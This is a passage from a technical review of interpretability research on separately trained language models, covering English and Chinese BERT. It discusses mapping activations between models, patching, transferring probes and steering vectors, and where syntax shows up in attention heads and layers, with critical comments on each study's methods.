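The word translation test used one vector per word, either taken from the embedding table or made by averaging the word's activations at a given layer over 500,000 sentences. A bilingual dictionary supplied word pairs. After rotation, the embedding-table vectors found translations slightly more reliably than fastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. The averaged activations did somewhat worse than fastText, and higher layers gave better results than lower ones.

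For sentence retrieval, Wu and colleagues fitted the rotation on averaged vectors of parallel XNLI sentences and tested it on a different collection, Tatoeba. This time the lower layers did best. They considered the accuracy surprisingly good for a rotation fitted on only 10,000 sentence pairs. It was still below the 95% or more achieved by LASER, a system trained on millions of parallel sentences.

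In the third test, they attached a component trained on English BERT to Chinese BERT. It had three steps:

1. Keep the first $i$ layers of English BERT fixed and train four new transformer layers and a parser on top of them, using English sentences only.
2. Fit a rotation from layer $i$ of Chinese BERT to layer $i$ of English BERT, using words that an alignment program has matched in the 10,000 parallel sentences.
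3. Run a Chinese sentence through the first $i$ layers of Chinese BERT, rotate the activations and give them to the English parser.

The parser never sees Chinese during training, so it can only work if the rotated activations carry grammatical information in the form it learned from English. Wu and colleagues did the same with a name tagger, which marks the names of people, places and organisations, and repeated both tests for French and Russian. Rotating middle layers worked best. Rotated activations generally gave worse results than a BERT trained on both languages, except in French parsing. The drop was smaller for parsing than for name tagging. Wu and colleagues suggest that a simple map may be enough to align syntax, while information about names needs more explicit alignment.

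The evidence for this interpretation is weak for Chinese. Elsewhere in the paper, a bilingual model fine-tuned on English parsing links only 28.8% of Chinese words correctly, compared with 73.2% of French words. The bilingual name tagger scores 63.6 out of 100 on Chinese. A parsing score that starts this low can fall much less than the name-tagging score, whatever the rotation does to syntax.

The three tests also favour different depths. These results can be consistent, because how well the parser does depends on what a layer contains as well as on how well the rotation fits it. The lowest layers may align well but contain too little syntax for the parser, while the highest may contain enough syntax but align badly. Four newly trained layers can also extract much that is not obvious in the activations. The middle-layer peak therefore doesn't show that the two models are most alike there.

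### English layers with another language's vocabulary

Another method keeps the layers fixed and fits a new vocabulary to them. In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019), Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama trained a BERT-style model on English, then froze all its layers and learned only a new table of word embeddings for another language, using the usual task of predicting hidden words. For tasks in the new language, they fine-tuned the layers on English examples and then swapped in the new embeddings.

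The resulting model performed about as well as multilingual models on standard tests of cross-lingual transfer. Layers trained only on English could evidently process another language if they received its words in a suitable form. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that a multilingual model needs neither a shared vocabulary nor joint training on several languages.

This is good evidence that much of what the layers do isn't specific to English. It is weaker evidence about separately trained models, because the new embeddings were trained to fit the frozen English layers. A model trained on Chinese from scratch might process Chinese quite differently, even though the English layers can also work for Chinese.

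Gogoulou, Ekgren and colleagues (2021) tested the opposite direction in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Monolingual Models*. They took models trained on four other languages and continued training them on English. All four did better on GLUE, a collection of English language tasks, than an English model trained from scratch. Some of the advantage may come from more training in total, but what the models had learned from the first language at least didn't hurt their performance.

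### Why the map with the larger error finds more translations

Zhou and colleagues compared rotations, affine maps and small neural networks on the Goldfish models. They used about 5,000 parallel sentences for each of the 36 language pairs and kept a fifth for testing. They represented each sentence as a position-weighted average of its activations and fitted the maps in both directions at every layer. To score a map, they transformed each test sentence's vector and checked whether the nearest vector in the other model, by cosine similarity, belonged to its translation. In a harder version of the test, the candidates also included the sentences used for fitting.

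| Map, last layer | Correct translation among test sentences | Correct translation among all sentences | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 |

The affine map had a lower error than the rotation for all 36 pairs, but the rotation found more translations for every pair on the harder test. Zhou and colleagues suggest this happens because fitting minimises squared distance, while retrieval depends on angles. A rotation keeps all the angles between a model's sentence vectors. An affine map can reduce its error by rescaling some directions more than others, which changes the angles.

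For example, suppose each vector has two coordinates, and the first is identical in both models. In the source model, the second is the target model's value plus random noise with the same variance as that value. Copying the second coordinate unchanged leaves an average squared error equal to the noise variance. Halving the coordinate cuts that error in half, so the affine map halves the coordinate, which a rotation can't do.

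Suppose one sentence has the target vector $(1, 1)$ and another has $(1, 0.2)$. If the noise for the first sentence is zero, the rotation gives exactly $(1, 1)$. The affine map gives $(1, 0.5)$, which has a cosine of 0.949 with the right target and 0.965 with the wrong one, so it retrieves the wrong sentence. The example shows that a map can lower its average error and still lose details that distinguish one sentence from another. It doesn't prove that rotations always do better, because for other sentences halving the second coordinate would help by reducing the noise.

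Retrieval with a rotation clearly works best in layers 6 to 8, although CKA between Goldfish models hardly changes from layer to layer. At layer 8, on the harder test, the rotation from English to Chinese found the right sentence 97.7% of the time. Retrieval is less accurate at the input layer, where a position-weighted average reflects little more than which words a sentence contains and roughly where they stand. The middle layers may therefore share something beyond words and their rough positions, though retrieval alone can't identify what it is.

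A high retrieval rate does not mean that the rotation reproduces most of the other model's activations. Zhou and colleagues measured the part it misses at layer 8 for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. That part is 79% to 93% as long as the target table, so in squared length the rotation accounts for only about 14% to 38% of the target. The same four pairs had retrieval rates of 92% or more at their best layers, so recognising a sentence among several thousand evidently requires only a modest part of its vector.

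Between 88% and 93% of the rotation's error lies outside the ten directions along which the target model's activations vary most. Zhou and colleagues argue that such an error can have no effect on what the model does if the model doesn't use the directions containing it. That may be right, but directions with little variation can still contain useful information. Holmström and colleagues found that probes could identify a token's language almost perfectly from directions that one popular measure discards. Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by intervening on it, but not by measuring retrieval.

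### Patching English activations into other models

Zhou and colleagues therefore inserted rotated activations into a running model as it completed sentences about capital cities. Suppose the English model's prompt is "The capital of Japan is" and the German model's prompt is "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" ("The capital of France is"). The researchers save the English model's activations at the last token of "Japan" in every layer and rotate each one with the map for its layer. They then run the German model and replace its activations at "Frankreich" with the rotated ones, from some starting layer through the last. If the German model can use the English model's information about Japan, "Tokio" should become more likely as the next word.

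The patch goes in at the country's name rather than at the end of the sentence, so the German model's own attention heads have to pick up the inserted information and use it to predict the answer. Zhou and colleagues had fitted the rotation only on pooled vectors of whole sentences, but here they applied it to single tokens in the middle of a prompt.

They used 30 countries, which gives 870 ordered pairs, and patched from English into French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models. There were three comparisons:

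- To estimate the best possible result, they patched the target model with its own activations for the other country. This succeeded for 76% to 98% of pairs, depending on the language.
- They inserted random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English activations. This succeeded about half the time.
- They inserted the English activations without rotating them. This succeeded less than half the time.

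The rotated activations succeeded for 66% to 85% of pairs. The highest rate was for German, where the model's own activations succeeded for 98%. This is the best evidence so far that separately trained monolingual models share more than a similar arrangement of sentences. The German model has a matching region for "Japan" and can also use an English model's activations for it once they are rotated.

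However, Zhou and colleagues count a pair as successful if the probability of the inserted country's capital goes up at all. A rise from 0.01% to 0.02% would count, even if "Paris" remained by far the most likely answer. This measure therefore doesn't establish the abstract's claim that the prediction flips to the English model's answer in most cases.

A patch could also succeed by making all capitals more likely. Zhou and colleagues found that the affine map did this. It often raised the probability of the original capital more than that of the new one, so they excluded it from the main results. The rotation's success rates don't compare the two capitals in this way. The random vectors show that not just any disturbance raises the probability of the right capital, but they don't resemble any country. Rotated activations for a third country would be a better control. If inserting "Brazil"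 raised the probability of "Tokio" as often as inserting "Japan" did, the rotation would have transferred only the information that the word is a country.

The starting layer also affects the results. Zhou and colleagues tried layers 1 to 8 and chose the best one for each target language, apparently using the same pairs that they then reported. With the start fixed at layer 2, the rate for German falls from 85% to 79.7%. They used this fixed start to test six other kinds of fact between English and German:

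| Fact | Pairs | Own activations | Rotated English | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City to country | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Country to continent | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Landmark to city | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Work to author | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| Work to composer | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Invention to inventor | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

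The rotated activations beat the random vectors on all seven sets. The chance level varies between sets and is not always 50%. Random vectors raise the probability of the right continent only 5.3% of the time, so a success rate of 53.3% for continents is more impressive than 78.6% for composers. In the two smallest sets, the rotated English activations do better than the German model's own, which is probably noise. Even the larger sets contain less independent evidence than their size suggests, because 870 pairs come from only 30 countries.

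### Moving probes and steering vectors

Researchers who study larger models often work with single directions instead of whole activations. A probe is a direction $w$ used to compute a score $w\cdot h$ for an activation $h$, for example to estimate how truthful a text is. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to an activation to change the model's output. If findings carry over, a direction from model A should also work in model B after a suitable mapping.

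The two kinds of direction need different translations. Suppose an affine map estimates A's activations from B's, $h_A\approx Mh_B+b$. Then

$$w\cdot h_A\approx (M^Tw)\cdot h_B+w\cdot b ,$$

so the probe for model B is $M^Tw$, which uses the map from B to A. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so it needs the map from A to B, and the offset cancels out. With a rotation, the map from B to A is the transpose of the map from A to B, and both rules give the same vector. With affine maps, they generally don't.

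An informal experiment by a single researcher suggests that moving probes between model families can be difficult. With maps fitted on 10,000 general texts, probes moved from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B were 71% accurate at recognising sports news, 64% at recognising toxic text and near chance (50%) at sentiment. The sports probe reached 97% when moved from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to a three-billion-parameter one, close to the 98.6% of a probe trained on the larger model. One pair of small models from different families is too little evidence to generalise from. Accuracy may also understate what carried over, since an imperfect map can shift a probe's cut-off point even if the probe still ranks the texts well.

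In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) ran a more thorough test on three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted affine maps on 12,800 neutral texts and used them to move directions for truthfulness and sentiment between all three models, which gives 12 combinations of property, source model and target model. They measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random text with the property higher than a random text without it. Chance is 0.5, and the models' own probes scored 0.96 to 0.98.

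Moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the part of their AUROC above chance (0.5). For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 that keeps 85% falls to about 0.90. Moved steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. But nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. AUROC also somewhat overstates how well the probes did, because it compresses scores near the maximum. On a scale without this compression, they kept 65% to 79%. The maps fitted texts about the two concepts less well than neutral texts, which may account for part of the loss in steering.

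Several groups have transferred directions between models in the same family. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M with little loss of accuracy, and moved vectors that change the language of a response from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map on the models' output vocabularies instead of their activations, and uses it to steer Llama-3-8B with vectors from smaller Llama models. Using this method on English and Chinese BERT would first require a dictionary to pair the two vocabularies.

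Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also steer large models with vectors mapped from small ones, but their formula adds the map's offset to every steering vector. Since the offset is the same for every concept, a random vector mapped the same way would be an important control.

*VERS* (2026) reports the largest jump in model size. A steering direction found in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters shortened the reasoning of every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235 billion parameters, once its strength was tuned for each model. Reading carried over less well than steering. A system was trained to describe the small model's activations in words and reconstruct them from the description. It recovered 63% of the variance in the small model's activations, but only 33% to 39% in those of two larger models. Sadeghi and Becker found the reverse,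 but the two studies measure reading very differently, and reconstructing an entire activation is much harder than detecting one property.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each new text by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred anchor texts, which removes the need to fit a map between models. These angles are much like one row of the similarity matrices used in CKA and RSA. Because each number refers to the same anchor in every model, a probe trained on these numbers in one model can run unchanged in another, even if the second model has a different width or depth.

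Bakker and Louizos trained such probes on models from several families. Probes moved to a target model kept, on average, 85% to 99% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on that model, depending on the task. These results include the step of choosing the most reliable source model, which used no labels from the target. As a control, they moved ordinary probes without a map between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth. These probes performed at chance, as expected if the models' coordinates don't correspond.

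Some probes fail when moved to another model. Probes that predict whether a model will answer a maths problem correctly had an AUROC of only 0.52 when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. Probes for the correct answer to two-choice TruthfulQA questions failed in the same way on Llama-3.2-3B. In both cases, the target model contained the information, but in a different arrangement from the one the probe had learned on the original model.

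All these larger models read the same texts in the probe experiments, and they probably learned from much of the same web text. Moving a probe from English to Chinese BERT would be a harder test. The anchor method might suit it, because the anchor texts don't have to be identical across models. Bakker and Louizos tried representing each anchor by the response each model wrote to it, so the texts differed between models, and the AUROC of their safety probes changed by at most 0.027. Translated sentences could serve as anchors in the same way, with no need to fit a rotation first.

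## Syntax and word boundaries in English and Chinese BERT

In their 2019 study of English BERT's attention, Clark and colleagues suggested checking whether attention heads capture the same grammatical relations in other languages. Zheng and Liu did this for Chinese BERT in 2023 using nearly the same method, so the two studies are unusually well matched for comparing the models. Both test for specific grammatical information and look for the components that carry it, which a similarity score or a fitted rotation does not do.

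### Heads for single relations

Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree in which every word but one depends on another word. In "she wrote a long letter", "long" depends on "letter", and "letter" depends on "wrote". The word that another depends on is its governor. (Linguists usually call it the "head", which would be confusing here.)

Clark and colleagues used annotated articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, while Zheng and Liu used two Chinese treebanks. The first has 8,460 sentences and follows Universal Dependencies (UD), an annotation scheme for over 100 languages. The second, the Chinese Dependency Treebank (CDT), has 49,996 sentences from the *People's Daily*.

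Chinese BERT's attention runs between characters, so Zheng and Liu first convert it into attention between words. If word $p$ has $|p|$ characters, its attention to word $q$ is

$$A_{pq}=\frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{i\in p}\sum_{j\in q}\alpha_{ij}.$$

Suppose the first character of 模型 gives the two characters of 预测 weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.5 and 0.2. The sums are 0.5 and 0.7, and their mean, 0.6, is the attention from 模型 to 预测. This rule favours long words because it adds up the attention to all their characters. If a head spread its attention evenly over a sentence, the longest word would receive the most. Clark and colleagues use the same rule, but this bias matters less in English, where most words are single tokens.

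The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each relation, followed by that of the best fixed-distance rule, such as "always choose the next word".

| Relation | English | Chinese, UD | Chinese, CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relations | 34.5 / 26.3 | 35.1 / 27.1 | 35.1 / 27.9 |
| Object and verb | 86.8 / 40.0 | 74.6 / 28.4 | 65.8 / 28.1 |
| Object and preposition | 76.3 / 34.6 | – | 77.7 / 34.2 |
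| Clause as complement | 48.8 / 12.4 | 42.7 / 14.1 | – |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 / 45.5 | 44.4 / 32.2 | 52.6 / 44.0 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 / 68.3 | 68.6 / 43.8 | – |
| Adverbial and verb | 48.8 / 40.2 | 61.7 / 57.6 | 54.8 / 48.5 |
| Nouns in a compound | 70.4 / 70.2 | 90.3 / 90.3 | – |

In both languages, no attention head does well on all relations together, but some do very well on a single relation. The relations also rank similarly in the two languages by how far the best head beats the rule. For objects of verbs, the margin is 47 points in English and 46 and 38 in the two Chinese treebanks. For subjects, it is only 13 points in English and 12 and 9 in Chinese.

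Some of the high scores are not evidence that a head has learned grammar. The next-word rule matches the best head for Chinese noun compounds and nearly matches it for English ones. It also comes close for Chinese numerals (92.3% for the head, 91.8% for the rule), and for one class of particles in CDT a fixed rule does as well as the best head. The same caution applies to Zheng and Liu's figure of over 99% accuracy for neighbouring words, since accuracy drops to about 60% for words two places apart.

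In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) also found that some heads in English BERT track particular syntactic relations but no single head tracks syntax as a whole. They used UD annotation, the scheme of the smaller Chinese treebank, so the pattern doesn't depend on how Clark and colleagues annotated their English text.

### Why the English and Chinese scores cannot be subtracted

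English BERT's best head for objects scores 12 points higher than Chinese BERT's on UD. Testing the same Chinese model on CDT instead lowers its score by 9 points and changes its best head from 7-2 to 6-8. Both the score and the choice of "the object head" therefore depend partly on the test sentences and their annotation, so the 12-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much better English BERT is at objects.

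Annotation schemes can also differ in which word depends on which. In CDT, a noun depends on its preposition, while in UD the preposition depends on the noun. Chinese BERT's best head scores 77.7% for the CDT relation but 37.8% for the UD one. The UD label also covers other small words, which may explain much of the gap. Similarly, in English phrases such as "the dog's tail", one head consistently attends to the "'s", while the treebank marks the noun before it. Clark and colleagues counted the "'s" as correct.

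Clark and colleagues score attention from a word to its governor separately from attention in the other direction, whereas Zheng and Liu ignore direction. The Chinese scores also depend on word boundaries marked by human annotators, which the model is never given.

Comparing each head with a fixed rule on the same treebank removes only some of these differences. A rule that is already right 90% of the time leaves a head only 10 points to gain, while a less accurate rule leaves more room. For adjectives, the margin over the rule is 25 points in Chinese and 7 in English, mainly because the next-word rule does much worse in Chinese, where the particle 的 often stands between an adjective and its noun.

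### All 144 heads together

If each head covers only one or two relations, the model's knowledge of syntax must be spread over many heads. Clark and colleagues therefore trained a simple parser on all of English BERT's attention maps at once, leaving BERT itself unchanged:

$$p(i\mid j)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ij}+u_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ji}\Bigr).$$

Here $p(i\mid j)$ is the probability that word $i$ is the governor of word $j$, and $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the attention from $i$ to $j$ in head $k$. Training sets only the weights $w_k$ and $u_k$. In a second version, the weights also depend on the two words, which are represented by fixed word vectors from outside BERT. For instance, for "the" and "cat", the parser can learn to rely on the head that links determiners to nouns.

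Zheng and Liu built similar parsers for Chinese. The table shows each parser's unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words for which it finds the right governor.

| Parser | English | Chinese, UD | Chinese, CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the next word | 26 | 29.6 | 31.4 |
| Attention from an untrained BERT, with word vectors | 30 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Word vectors and distance only | 58 | 44.6 | 45.7 |
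| BERT's attention only | 61 | 51.6 | 54.0 |
| BERT's attention, with word vectors | 77 | 67.7 | 68.2 |

The same parsers rank highest in both languages. The full parser makes about 45% fewer errors in English, and 42% fewer in each Chinese treebank, than a parser that uses only word vectors and distance. The untrained networks do badly, so the information comes from training, not the architecture. This is good evidence that both models' attention maps contain much of a sentence's dependency structure.

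The Chinese scores are lower throughout, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese BERT encodes less syntax. The two studies use word vectors from different sources, and even without BERT, the parser scores 12 to 13 points lower in Chinese. Zheng and Liu also describe a single weight per head, while Clark and colleagues use two, one for each direction of attention.

### Heads that follow position

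Many heads do not track grammar. In English BERT, four heads give more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five give as much to the next token. *Does Chinese BERT Encode Word Structure?* (Wang, Cui and Zhang, 2020) found similar heads in Chinese BERT. Head 7-4 gives 92% of its attention to the previous character, and layers 1, 2 and 4 each have a head that gives about 60% to the next character.

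Both models also attend heavily to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a text. In English BERT, the separator receives over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. In Chinese BERT, at least one head in each of layers 8 to 12 gives the separator more than 80% of its attention. These figures can't be compared directly, because the English one is an average over heads and the Chinese one describes the strongest head in each layer.

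Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. In the English object head, for example, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also calculated that, from layer 5 on, small changes in attention to the separator would have little effect on BERT's predictions, which supports their explanation for English. The pattern carries over to Chinese BERT, but Wang and colleagues measured only where the attention goes, so its function there remains untested.

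### The depth of the specialised heads

Zheng and Liu's results for individual heads support their claim about the middle layers well. Of the 17 UD relations they list, 15 have their best head in layers 5 to 9, as do all 12 CDT relations. The best heads for the 14 English relations that Clark and colleagues list are all in layers 4 to 9.

The mean layer of the best head is also similar, at 6.6 for English, 6.7 for Chinese UD and 7.7 for CDT, if both papers count layers from one. These means cover 14, 17 and 12 relations, but the observations aren't all independent, since one English head, 4-10, is the best for four relations. Still, it would be surprising for both models to have nearly all their best heads in the same six layers by chance.

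### What the activation probes find

The results from activations are less consistent. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, trained probes on the CLS vector from every layer of English BERT. Accuracy was highest at layer 6 for the depth of the syntax tree, at layer 7 for the sequence of a sentence's main constituents, and at layer 9 for recognising sentences with two neighbouring words swapped. The claim about middle layers that Zheng and Liu cite comes mainly from these results.

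In Zheng and Liu's own probes, accuracy peaks at layer 12 on every task. The table gives the accuracy of the trained model and then of an untrained one on the two tasks that both studies used.

| Layer | Tree depth, English | Tree depth, Chinese | Swap, English | Swap, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.9 / 29.8 | 42.3 / 43.4 | 50.3 / 50.0 | 87.6 / 70.5 |
| 3 | 39.7 / 29.3 | 41.0 / 43.8 | 64.9 / 50.0 | 83.7 / 66.7 |
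| 6 | 41.3 / 28.3 | 47.8 / 43.5 | 82.9 / 50.0 | 87.5 / 68.4 |
| 9 | 38.5 / 27.7 | 75.1 / 43.8 | 87.0 / 49.9 | 84.5 / 51.4 |
| 12 | 34.7 / 27.8 | 79.8 / 41.8 | 86.4 / 50.0 | 94.9 / 50.1 |

The Chinese peak at layer 12 is convincing only for tree depth, where accuracy rises steadily from layer 7 on. For swapped characters, accuracy is only half a point higher at layer 12 (94.9%) than at layer 5 (94.4%), and it varies widely in between, falling from 93.7% at layer 7 to 76.4% at layer 8. Zheng and Liu trained each probe for only one pass through the data, which may explain some of this noise.

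The untrained Chinese model also does better relative to its trained counterpart than the untrained English model does. It beats the trained model on tree depth in layers 1 to 3. Zheng and Liu suggest that the task needs a fairly complete structure, which the lower layers do not yet encode. The untrained model's 43% could come from sentence length, since longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, or from always guessing a common depth. In a third task, identifying the relation between two words, the untrained model is ahead in layers 3 and 4, with 93.8% against 89.3% at layer 3. A probe can evidently solve much of that task from the words alone.

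The tasks differ between the languages. Jawahar and colleagues use a test set of English sentences in which two words have been swapped, while Zheng and Liu swap two Chinese characters. Swapping the characters of 模型 ("model") produces something that isn't a word, so a probe can detect many swaps without using any information about syntax.

The middle-layer heads are compatible with the late peak for tree depth, because a head score identifies the layer where attention links two words, while a probe score measures what a classifier can read from the activations afterwards. Information that heads add in layers 5 to 9 may stay readable up to layer 12. It becomes harder to read towards the top in English BERT, but not in Zheng and Liu's tree-depth results for Chinese.

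### The same discourse probes in four languages

*Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (Koto, Lau and Baldwin, 2021) provides a better test of depth because it uses the same kinds of probe on separately trained English, Chinese, German and Spanish BERT models. Its tasks concern how sentences and clauses fit together in a longer text. The table lists the layers that scored highest.

| Task | English | Chinese | German | Spanish |
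|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next sentence | 12 | 12 | 7, 9, 11, 12 | 7–12 |
| Put shuffled sentences in order | 6 | 7 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
| Choose a connective, such as "although" | 9, 11 | 9, 11 | 10 | – |
| Tell the main clause or passage from the supporting one | 8 | 7, 8, 10 | 8 | 10–11 |
| Name the relation between two passages | 7–9 | 9–10 | 8, 10 | 10 |
| Split a text into its basic units | 6–7 | 6–10 | 7 | 8 |

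The English and Chinese scores always peak within two layers of each other, although their values differ a good deal. Koto and colleagues conclude that the best layers for a task are consistent across languages. In a 24-layer English BERT, the score for naming relations peaks at layers 17 and 18, roughly the same relative depth as the peak in the 12-layer model.

Pooling may account for part of this agreement. For most of these tasks, Koto and colleagues used the CLS vector, which contains little about the text in the early layers. In the first four layers of Chinese BERT, the connective probe scores 0.36, the score it would get by always choosing the most common label. The probe for splitting a text into units reads each token directly and already scores 0.70 at layer 1. The curves may therefore be similar partly because CLS vectors take equally long to gather information in both models.

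Koto and colleagues ran each probe three times but used only one trained BERT per language, so their results can't show how much the best layer would vary between two English models trained with different seeds. Zheng and Liu's peaks at layer 12 do look unusual next to these results, since most of the other scores for the same Chinese model drop slightly in the top layers.

### From characters to words

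Wang and colleagues tested whether Chinese BERT learns which characters form a word by training a linear probe to label each character as the beginning, middle or end of a word, or as a single-character word. They scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of its proposed words that are correct with the share of real words it finds.

On the Chinese Treebank, F1 rose from 80.7 at layer 1 to 91.5 at layer 3, peaked at 92.2 at layer 4, and fell to 89.7 at layer 12. Four other collections gave similar curves, with peaks at layer 4 or 7. Specialised segmentation systems score 96 to 97. Scores for layers 3 to 11 are within about 1.3 points of each other, so the curve looks more like an early rise followed by a plateau than the concentration of word information in the middle layers that Wang and colleagues describe.

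The probe results lack a comparison with an untrained model, which might also do quite well because some characters usually begin words and others usually end them. The attention heads provide separate evidence about word boundaries. When head 3-10 processes the first character of a word, it gives 65% of its attention to the last character of the same word. A general tendency to attend to the next character can't explain this, because no head in layer 3 gives that character more than 32% of its attention on average.

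If building words from characters delays syntax in Chinese BERT, the delay seems small. Word boundaries are almost fully readable by layer 3, and the specialised syntax heads sit at most about one layer higher than in English BERT.

Knowledge about words also varies between Chinese models. Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?*, trained several models on the same 80 billion characters. One learned to predict single masked characters, and another all the characters of a masked word. When one character was missing, the first model filled it in correctly 77.2% of the time and the second 56.6%. When two were missing, the second model did better, by 42.9% to 36.7%. A finding about how one Chinese BERT combines characters may therefore not carry over even to another Chinese BERT.

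### Constructions and particles without a direct English counterpart

Zheng and Liu also looked at Chinese words that have no exact English equivalent. Bǎ (把) moves an object in front of its verb, so that "he broke the cup" becomes, word for word, "he bǎ cup break". Bèi (被) marks a passive. The particles -zhe, -le and -guo follow a verb and show whether an action is continuing, complete or part of someone's past experience. For each of these words, they measured how often its strongest attention goes to its governor. The table again gives the best head followed by the best fixed-distance rule.

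| Word | UD | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| bǎ | 56.3 / 38.8 | 84.7 / 31.6 |
| bèi | 87.5 / 71.8 | 90.3 / 59.2 |
| -zhe | 100 / 100 | 99.0 / 99.0 |
| -le | 90.0 / 89.2 | 90.7 / 90.4 |
| -guo | 100 / 100 | 98.2 / 98.2 |

For bǎ and bèi, the heads clearly beat the rule. The best head for bèi is 6-11 in both treebanks, which makes it one of the more stable findings about Chinese BERT. The best head for bǎ changes from 6-10 in one treebank to 4-1 in the other. The UD scores for bǎ are all multiples of 1/103, so they may come from as few as 103 examples.

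The aspect particles almost always follow their verb directly, and the heads find the verb no better than a rule that always picks the preceding word, as Zheng and Liu note for -zhe and -guo. They also argue that the lower layers hold knowledge about word forms, because the best heads for the particles are in layers 2 to 4. But if a head only needs to look one word back, its layer shows where Chinese BERT has heads for neighbouring words, not where it represents completed or continuing actions.

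The auxiliary "was" in "was broken" is a rough English counterpart to bèi. English BERT's best head links such auxiliaries to their verbs 82.5% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the rule. Both models therefore have a head that links a passive marker to its governor. Subject-verb agreement, however, can't be tested on Chinese BERT, because Chinese verbs don't change with their subject. Jawahar and colleagues probed English BERT's layers for whether a verb should be singular or plural when other nouns stand between it and its subject. Layer 8 did best with up to two misleading nouns, and layer 9 with three or four.

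### Fine-tuning on inference

The effects reported for fine-tuning differ sharply between the two languages. Htut and colleagues fine-tuned English BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and saw no substantial change in the dependencies they could extract from its attention. After Zheng and Liu fine-tuned Chinese BERT on a similar task, the attention-only parser's accuracy on UD fell from 51.6% to 7.0%. They conclude that the model lost much of its knowledge of sentence structure.

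A failed training run seems more likely. Even for neighbouring words, accuracy fell from 99% to 9%, about the level of a network with random weights. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Chinese BERT on different data for an inference task, and word segmentation scores dropped by only 1.3 points on average. If the network had lost nearly everything it learned in pretraining, those scores should have dropped far more.

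### At which level each finding carries over

None of these studies compares the overall geometry of the two models. For the other levels, the evidence supports the following judgements.

| Finding in English BERT | Level | Chinese BERT |
|---|---|---|
| A parser can recover most dependencies from attention | Information | Carries over |
| Separate heads track objects, subjects and other relations, and none tracks all of them | Functional role | Carries over, most clearly for objects |
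| Some heads attend to neighbours or to the separator | Functional role | The pattern carries over, but only the English study tested its effect on predictions |
| Specialised heads are in layers 4 to 9 | Depth | Carries over |
| Probes for syntax do best in the middle layers | Depth | Unsettled, because the Chinese probes are noisy and the tasks differ |
| Discourse tasks have characteristic best layers | Depth | Carries over, with a reservation about the CLS vector |
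| Head 8-10 finds objects | Numbered component | Does not carry over |

A judgement that a finding "carries over" here rests on one trained model per language.

### Probing since 2025

Newer work supports the claim about middle layers, but in a weaker form. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of syntax in transformers published up to July 2025. Of the 56 probing studies that report where syntax is easiest to detect, more point to the middle layers than to any others. They usually describe the middle layers as stronger, without claiming that other layers lack syntax. However, 69% of the 337 studies cover only English, and BERT accounts for 30% of the results, so much of this agreement comes from researchers studying the same language and often the same model.

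*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) probed 13 newer decoders from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families with English sentences. In every model, the probes responded to the boundary of a clause with a tensed verb in most layers (median 94%, minimum 63%). These results fit poorly with the idea that syntax is confined to a narrow band of layers.

*Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025) finds that early layers contribute strongly to its probes' predictions about discourse, and that the contribution rises again in layers 30 to 38. Koto and colleagues' BERT models did best on discourse in later layers, but the two results don't contradict each other because the newer probes use attention patterns rather than a CLS vector.

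Some recent work on Chinese tests models' behaviour instead of examining their layers. *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (2025) examines how models interpret the reflexive pronoun ziji ("self"), using prompts and the probabilities that models assign to sentences. Such tests matter because probe results may not predict behaviour. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) evaluated 32 models and found that the syntactic features they extracted with probes did not predict how well the models handled specific points of English grammar. So even if probes worked equally well on English and Chinese BERT, that would not show that the two models use syntax equally well.

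## Circuits, neurons and features in separately trained models

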